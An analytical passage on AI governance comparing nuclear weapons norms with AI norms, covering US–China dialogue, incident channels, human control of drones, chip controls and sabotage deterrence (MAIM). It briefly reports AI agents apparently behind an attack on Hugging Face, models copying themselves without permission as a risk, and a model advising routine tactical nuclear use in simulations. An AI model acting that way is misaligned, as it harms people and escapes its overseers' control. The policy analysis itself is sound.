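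Such accidents make a norm harder to sustain. The earlier game assumed that a rival never mistakes compliance for a violation. To drop that assumption, let f be the chance in each period that an accident involving a complying state's AI looks deliberate and ends the norm. Here q is the chance that the norm ends in a period when the state really does violate it. Compliance then pays if

B − c ≤ d(q − f)L/(1 − d + d·f)

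A violation now raises the chance of collapse only from f to q, and the norm is less worth preserving because an accident may destroy it anyway. With the same values as before (d = 0.9, L = 2 and c = 0) and f = 0.1, q must be at least 0.31 to deter a violation worth 2, compared with 0.11 without accidents. Even certain detection cannot deter a violation worth more than about 8.5, compared with 18 before.

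The victim could try to preserve the norm by forgiving anything that might have been an accident. That would lower f, but it would also lower q, because a government that had ordered an attack could blame its software. Forgiveness works only if the victim can tell accidents from attacks, for example because the other side hands over the agent's records and lets outsiders examine them.

Another solution is to hold states responsible for harm whether or not they intended it. In general, international law treats a private company's act as the state's own only if the state directed or controlled it. Space law is stricter. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite crashed in northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation without having to argue that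 the Soviet Union had intended the crash, and eventually received three million Canadian dollars. A similar rule for AI agents would give governments a reason to supervise their companies more closely. The victim would still have to find out where the agent came from, which is much harder than identifying a satellite.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). Many people doubted that it would achieve much. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, called the scepticism "appropriate" but thought Trump was right to raise the subject, because a model built in either country can cause harm anywhere.

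Negotiators discussed AI again just before the presidents met in Washington in September, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". After the summit, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They did not sign a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

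On 10 November Bessent said the United States wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary did not include these topics. Shared testing methods could start a development norm, since two governments that test for the same dangers may come to expect each other to act on the results. But exchanging methods does not oblige either government to hold back a model that fails.

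The presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI. Two days before the summit, neither government had announced a separate date for the dialogue, and the accounts of the meeting don't mention a separate session or the opening of the channel. The presidents' next opportunity to discuss AI is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

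The governments have not said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what the other side should do after a warning. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, argues that without shared criteria a technical fault could still look like an attack. The threshold for reporting is difficult to set. If it is too low, officials will learn to ignore frequent reports of minor faults, and if it is too high, the first report may arrive in the middle of a crisis.

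A common model for the AI channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that they operate around the clock. They handle routine messages, such as missile launch notifications, so their staff are used to communicating before anything goes wrong. The staff of an AI channel used only for emergencies would not get this practice, and Chinese officials have refused American calls on the existing military hotline.

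A warning also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they worked out that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

AI incidents add another delay because a government may depend on a company to tell it what happened. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been Chinese, the US government could have sincerely denied American involvement throughout that week.

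## Nuclear and AI norms compared, condition by condition

A government may have to wait a week for a company to explain what its AI system has done. This rarely happens with nuclear weapons, because a nuclear power keeps them with its own forces. The other handicaps of AI norms vary from norm to norm. The table compares nuclear and AI norms on the seven conditions that helped earlier weapons norms to hold. Non-acquisition is the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. The verdicts are rough judgements as of December 2026, and others could reasonably disagree with several of them.

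| Condition | Nuclear non-use | Non-acquisition | Human control of nuclear use | Limits on autonomous weapons | Limits on advanced AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Yes | Fairly | Only at the final order | No | No |
| Visible violations | Always | Often | Almost never | Rarely | Largest training runs only |
| Loss if rivals do the same | Severe against a nuclear rival | Severe | Severe | Moderate | Disputed |
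| Limited or replaceable benefit | So far | For most states | For most governments | No | No |
| Acceptance by key states | Mostly, with exceptions | All but a few | In words, by five of nine | No | No |
| Domestic anchoring | Mixed | Strong in most members | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Stigma | Stronger among officials than the public | Strong | Strong but untested | Growing | Weak |

### The cells that decide the outcome

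A norm can survive even if it fails most of the conditions. Outsiders can almost never detect a breach of human control over nuclear weapons, but few governments would gain from one, so the norm depends little on fear of discovery. An army that lets drones choose their own targets gains a lot and probably won't be caught. In the earlier game, a large gain (B) and a small chance of being caught (q) lead to violations unless officials are very reluctant to break the rule.

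The norm against nuclear use is also most vulnerable on the benefit condition, because it has not yet been tested by a nuclear-armed state facing destruction. Kenneth Payne warns in *AI Arms and Influence* that the record may make the taboo look stronger than it is, since researchers can study only crises that ended without nuclear use. Luck could also have produced much the same record over the past eighty years.

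Most states can do without a nuclear bomb, so the weaknesses of the non-acquisition norm hardly matter for them, but they matter a great deal in a few cases. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto powers over AI, lists these weaknesses as warnings. Inspectors needed intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to help uncover secret work in Iraq and Iran. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and faced limited consequences. States with a veto in the UN Security Council can shield themselves and their allies.

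In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control of its weapons. They think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet Perimeter system as a precedent. If they are right, the governments most afraid of a first strike benefit most from automation, a difference that is lost when all nine nuclear powers are averaged together.

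Limits on advanced AI fail mainly on the conditions of benefit and acceptance. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with earlier subjects of arms control and finds that chemical and biological weapons had little strategic value, while nuclear weapons had great value but only to the military. AI is valuable to both the military and the whole economy. A government that forgoes advanced AI may lose economic growth as well as military strength, whereas forgoing nuclear weapons saves money.

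Governments would also struggle to agree on what each was giving up. Naval powers could count battleships in 1922, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two rivals could each believe that the same limit favoured the other.

### Four differences between the bomb and AI

A nuclear explosion either happens or it doesn't, so the norm against nuclear use had a clear line from the start. Possession is nearly as clear-cut. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) observe that even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms a state's position. AI is more like engines or electricity, because its value depends on how well it performs. Human control over a weapon is also a matter of degree.

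AI norms need artificial limits on matters of degree, but negotiators have set such limits before. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out that nuclear technology has no inherent boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments negotiated one, and most proliferation crises have been disputes about where it lay. The 2015 agreement with Iran, for example, capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent. Physics did not dictate that figure, but once the agreement had set it, enriching to 5 per cent was a breach.

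Hiroshima gave people everywhere the same picture of what to fear. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) adds that images of hydrogen bomb tests and accidents such as Chernobyl reinforced the fear. He doubts that the public will ever see AI in the same way. He also finds descriptions of AI catastrophes less detailed than the nuclear war scenarios that guided policy.

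Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved believed they could not stop it, and the IAEA opened only in 1957. In the 1960s President Kennedy still feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb within a decade. Governments wrote most of the nuclear rules long after the shock, so although the lack of a comparable AI disaster weakens stigma, it doesn't rule out agreement.

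Stigma may not affect AI models as it affects people. Payne suggests that the nuclear taboo rests partly on gut reactions to images of Hiroshima, which AI models may not fully share. In his simulated crises, one model, Claude, wrote about using tactical nuclear weapons as a routine way to manage escalation. If that is typical, a leader who relies on such advice loses one of the restraints that leaders have had since 1945.

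A third difference is who builds the technology. A 1946 American law gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, but no such body owns the means of making AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the American military once developed technologies that civilian companies later adopted, but now relies heavily on civilian inventions. To keep an AI norm, the American government would have to restrain the companies whose lead it wants to preserve. The scientists who shaped nuclear arms control mostly worked on government programmes, while AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests.

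The last difference is how widely each technology is used. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so governments could restrict nuclear technology without affecting most of the economy. A limit on training general-purpose AI might hold back medicine, banking and logistics as well as weapons. This is a serious objection to limits on development, but it hardly applies to a rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch, because that rule doesn't restrict any civilian use.

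### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Horowitz and Kahn argue mainly against an "IAEA for AI", which Sam Altman of OpenAI and others have proposed. They describe nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, in which suppliers sell nuclear material to some states for energy and deny it to others that want weapons. A cartel works only if it controls something nobody can get elsewhere. Chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium, but smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. States will also need the best chips less if freely available models are good enough for most business and military purposes.

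Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on organisations that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These bodies could help with reliability and testing, but they are less useful where a government sees an advantage in breaking the standard.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that they use the analogy in three ways that do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be very similar. The first is to borrow concepts, such as deterrence. The second is to learn from failures, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and an AI plan that locked in one country's lead would probably meet the same response.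 The third is to make bold proposals respectable, because statesmen once seriously considered giving up control of the bomb.

Hatz makes a good case that differences can be instructive, but that is true of almost any comparison and doesn't show why the nuclear case should get more attention than aviation or medicine. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons: nuclear weapons pose a comparably grave danger, rival superpowers have a long record of verifying limits on them, and AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. The first two are reasons to study the nuclear record, but the third is only a reason to explain an argument in nuclear terms.

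Vermeer avoids choosing a single model. He compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and considers three possible futures:

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track, nuclear governance may suit it.
- If it poses little danger, governments could leave most of the rules to its developers, as they did with the internet.
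- If it is dangerous but cheap, shared rules among researchers, like those in genetic engineering, may work better than strict controls. Vermeer treats American controls on encryption as a warning here, not as a model.

Röhrlich likewise thinks history offers lessons but no blueprints. In her account, governments adopted the nuclear rules they could agree on, even when stronger ones were available.

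The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Hatz doesn't want to copy the IAEA and Horowitz and Kahn don't oppose governing AI. They do disagree about whether nuclear ideas are worth the effort. Horowitz and Kahn think pursuing an IAEA for AI takes time away from more practical work. Horowitz and Kahn also disagree with many supporters of nuclear-style controls about what advanced AI will be like. They concede that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make it more like nuclear weapons, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

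Their argument is strongest against trying to stop the spread of ordinary models. It is weaker against limits on the very largest training runs, which still need many scarce chips. It hardly applies to the norm of human control over nuclear weapons, which never depended on denying anyone equipment. For autonomous weapons, the argument makes norms more important, because if governments cannot keep the technology from one another, they have to rely mostly on rules about how to use it.

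### Strengthening a weak condition

A more narrowly worded norm can set a clearer limit and require a state to give up less. In the early 1970s, scientists worried that bacteria with altered DNA might cause cancer, and many of them stopped certain experiments. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Vermeer reports that laboratories everywhere observed the pause. The question was narrow and technical, and the scientists expected to resume the experiments soon. An open letter in 2023 asked for a much broader pause in training powerful AI, and even many of its signatories ignored it.

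*Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) identifies the lack of red lines, particularly for AI that nobody could control or contain, as the main gap in global AI governance. But a red line against "uncontrollable AI" would be too vague to apply. The proposed ban on models copying themselves without permission is narrower, and investigators could look for the copies.

Published doctrine can improve several conditions at once. A nuclear power could state whether a launch order given in advance counts as a human decision, and use the same wording in orders to its forces. Other governments could then quote a specific statement, and officers would have a reason to question an order that contradicted it. A public statement proves little if military plans contradict it, as they did with the Soviet no-first-use pledge.

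Domestic law makes a norm more secure, because a government must usually change the law openly before it can lawfully change its conduct. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had broken Chinese regulations and went to prison for three years. Vermeer counts the case as a failure of governance, because other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. The punishment may still deter others. Law can bind companies in the same way, but it can hardly bind a government that controls its courts.

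Incident notification helps rivals tell accidents from attacks. Hatz cites a proposal that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report, which would leave less room for argument during a crisis. In the earlier formula, suppose that reporting cut the chance of an accident destroying the norm from 0.1 to 0.05 in each period. The detection probability needed to deter a violation worth 2 would then fall from 0.31 to 0.21, even if reporting exposed no violations.

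Partial verification can start with what inspectors can see. According to Hatz, a study of the intermediate-range missile treaty recommends making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. For example, an army might use different hardware in weapons that need an operator's approval and weapons that don't, so that inspectors would not have to read secret software.

A state can also help its rivals comply. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if a rival loses control of its weapons or its AI. Hatz reports that sharing more complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust, because each side may expose its secrets.

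### Turning "meaningful human control" into a rule

Many supporters of limits on autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control". Take the drone with two settings described earlier, which either waits for an operator or attacks anything that its software scores highly enough. For the phrase to settle which setting is allowed, governments would have to answer five questions:

1. Which decision must a person make? The decision to attack a particular target, as well as the decision to launch the drone.
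2. Who makes it? A trained operator, whom the system identifies in its records.
3. What must she know? She must see the target herself, and not only the software's label and score.
4. How long does her approval last? Ten minutes, and only for that target.
5. What happens if jamming cuts the link? The drone may finish an approved attack but may not choose a new target.

The answers give a rule like this:

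*A drone may attack a person or a crewed vehicle only if a trained operator has seen a live image of that target and approved the attack within the previous ten minutes. A drone that loses contact may complete an approved attack but may not select another target. The armed forces must keep a record of every image and approval for five years.*

The numbers are arbitrary, but they make cases easier to decide. If an operator approves a strike on a tank and the drone hits that tank after jamming cuts the link, she has kept the rule. If the tank escapes and the drone attacks another one, the army has broken the rule. A commander also breaks the rule by marking an area on a map and letting drones attack any vehicle inside it, although the text that experts agreed in September 2026 might allow this. A ship's defences against missiles fall outside the rule because they do not attack people or crewed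 vehicles.

An operator might still approve every target. If she supervises 12 drones and each finds a target every two minutes, she has ten seconds for each decision. The rule could require at least 30 seconds per decision, which would limit her to 20 approvals in ten minutes. Records showing 60 approvals in that time would be evidence of a breach.

One of the two main ways outsiders could discover violations is by examining the software in crashed drones, as an enemy could do in wartime. Suppose the enemy recovers readable software from one in every hundred drones flown. If an army flies 50 drones with the forbidden setting, the chance that the enemy finds it in at least one is about 40 per cent. With 300 drones, it is about 95 per cent. In peacetime few drones crash in enemy territory, so the chance of discovery, q, would stay close to zero.

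Another way would be for the armed forces to publish a digital fingerprint of their records each day, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the records. The code would reveal nothing about the targets, but a court or a later government could use it to check that nobody had rewritten the records. It could not show that the records were accurate when they were written, or that they covered every flight.

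The stricter rule would improve the first two rows of the table, but it would also be somewhat harder to accept, as shown when a similar requirement was removed from the experts' text. It would still let drones steer themselves to an approved target, which is how Ukraine's drones gained much of their accuracy, so an army would give up less than under a ban on all autonomy. Willing states could adopt the rule first and put it in their own military manuals.

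### Denying chips

Restricting the supply of chips makes advanced AI harder to build, whatever a government intends. This is most useful where a norm is weak, but it can weaken the norm further. Because American controls do not bind American laboratories, China is likely to see later American proposals for restraint as another way to keep it behind, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The NPT was also unequal, but it offered states without nuclear weapons something in return.

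Controls can also cause unexpected harms. The United States once restricted exports of strong encryption, so companies made weaker versions for foreign customers. Vermeer reports that researchers in 2023 connected this practice with flaws in a radio standard used by emergency services in many countries. The controls also did not stop the knowledge from spreading. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls mainly delay competitors. Governments could use the delay to negotiate a shared limit, which would make the controls easier to defend as enforcement of a common rule.

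### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a more forceful way to influence what states intend. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that if one state tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that knowing this should deter every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think a moratorium could not be enforced without verification, and see the threat of sabotage as leverage for obtaining inspections.

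Sabotage has an advantage over the punishments in the earlier game because it aims to stop a state from gaining a decisive lead. The punishments follow a violation, when a state with such a lead might no longer care about them. But sabotage also depends on detection. If a rival has an even chance of discovering a secret project in time, and an even chance of wrecking it once discovered, the project has a three in four chance of surviving.

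The threat of attack could support a norm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating responses to AI development that violates a norm, from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. The threat alone might lead governments to police their own projects, but only if they know which projects would provoke an attack. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that MAIM's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether its threats are credible. The same weaknesses, shown in the first two rows of the table, hold back a norm on AI development.

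Critics at RAND call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage can be self-defence. It also predicts that norms will adapt to strategic realities, but concedes that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. That concession weakens its case, because until rivals agree on what counts as a provocation, a government whose data centre is attacked will treat the attack itself as one. Sabotage therefore relies on an agreed norm at least as much as it helps to enforce one.

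Carrying out the threat could do lasting damage, because governments would then have reason to hide and protect their projects, making violations harder to detect. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. The strikes on Iran are a partial precedent, because they left inspectors knowing less than before. AI might be even harder to account for after an attack, because a government could copy a trained model to another site before the missiles arrived.

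In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. His approach would give a rival less reason to hide what it is doing. It also requires each government to trust the other's restraint, which will be hard for the United States and China.
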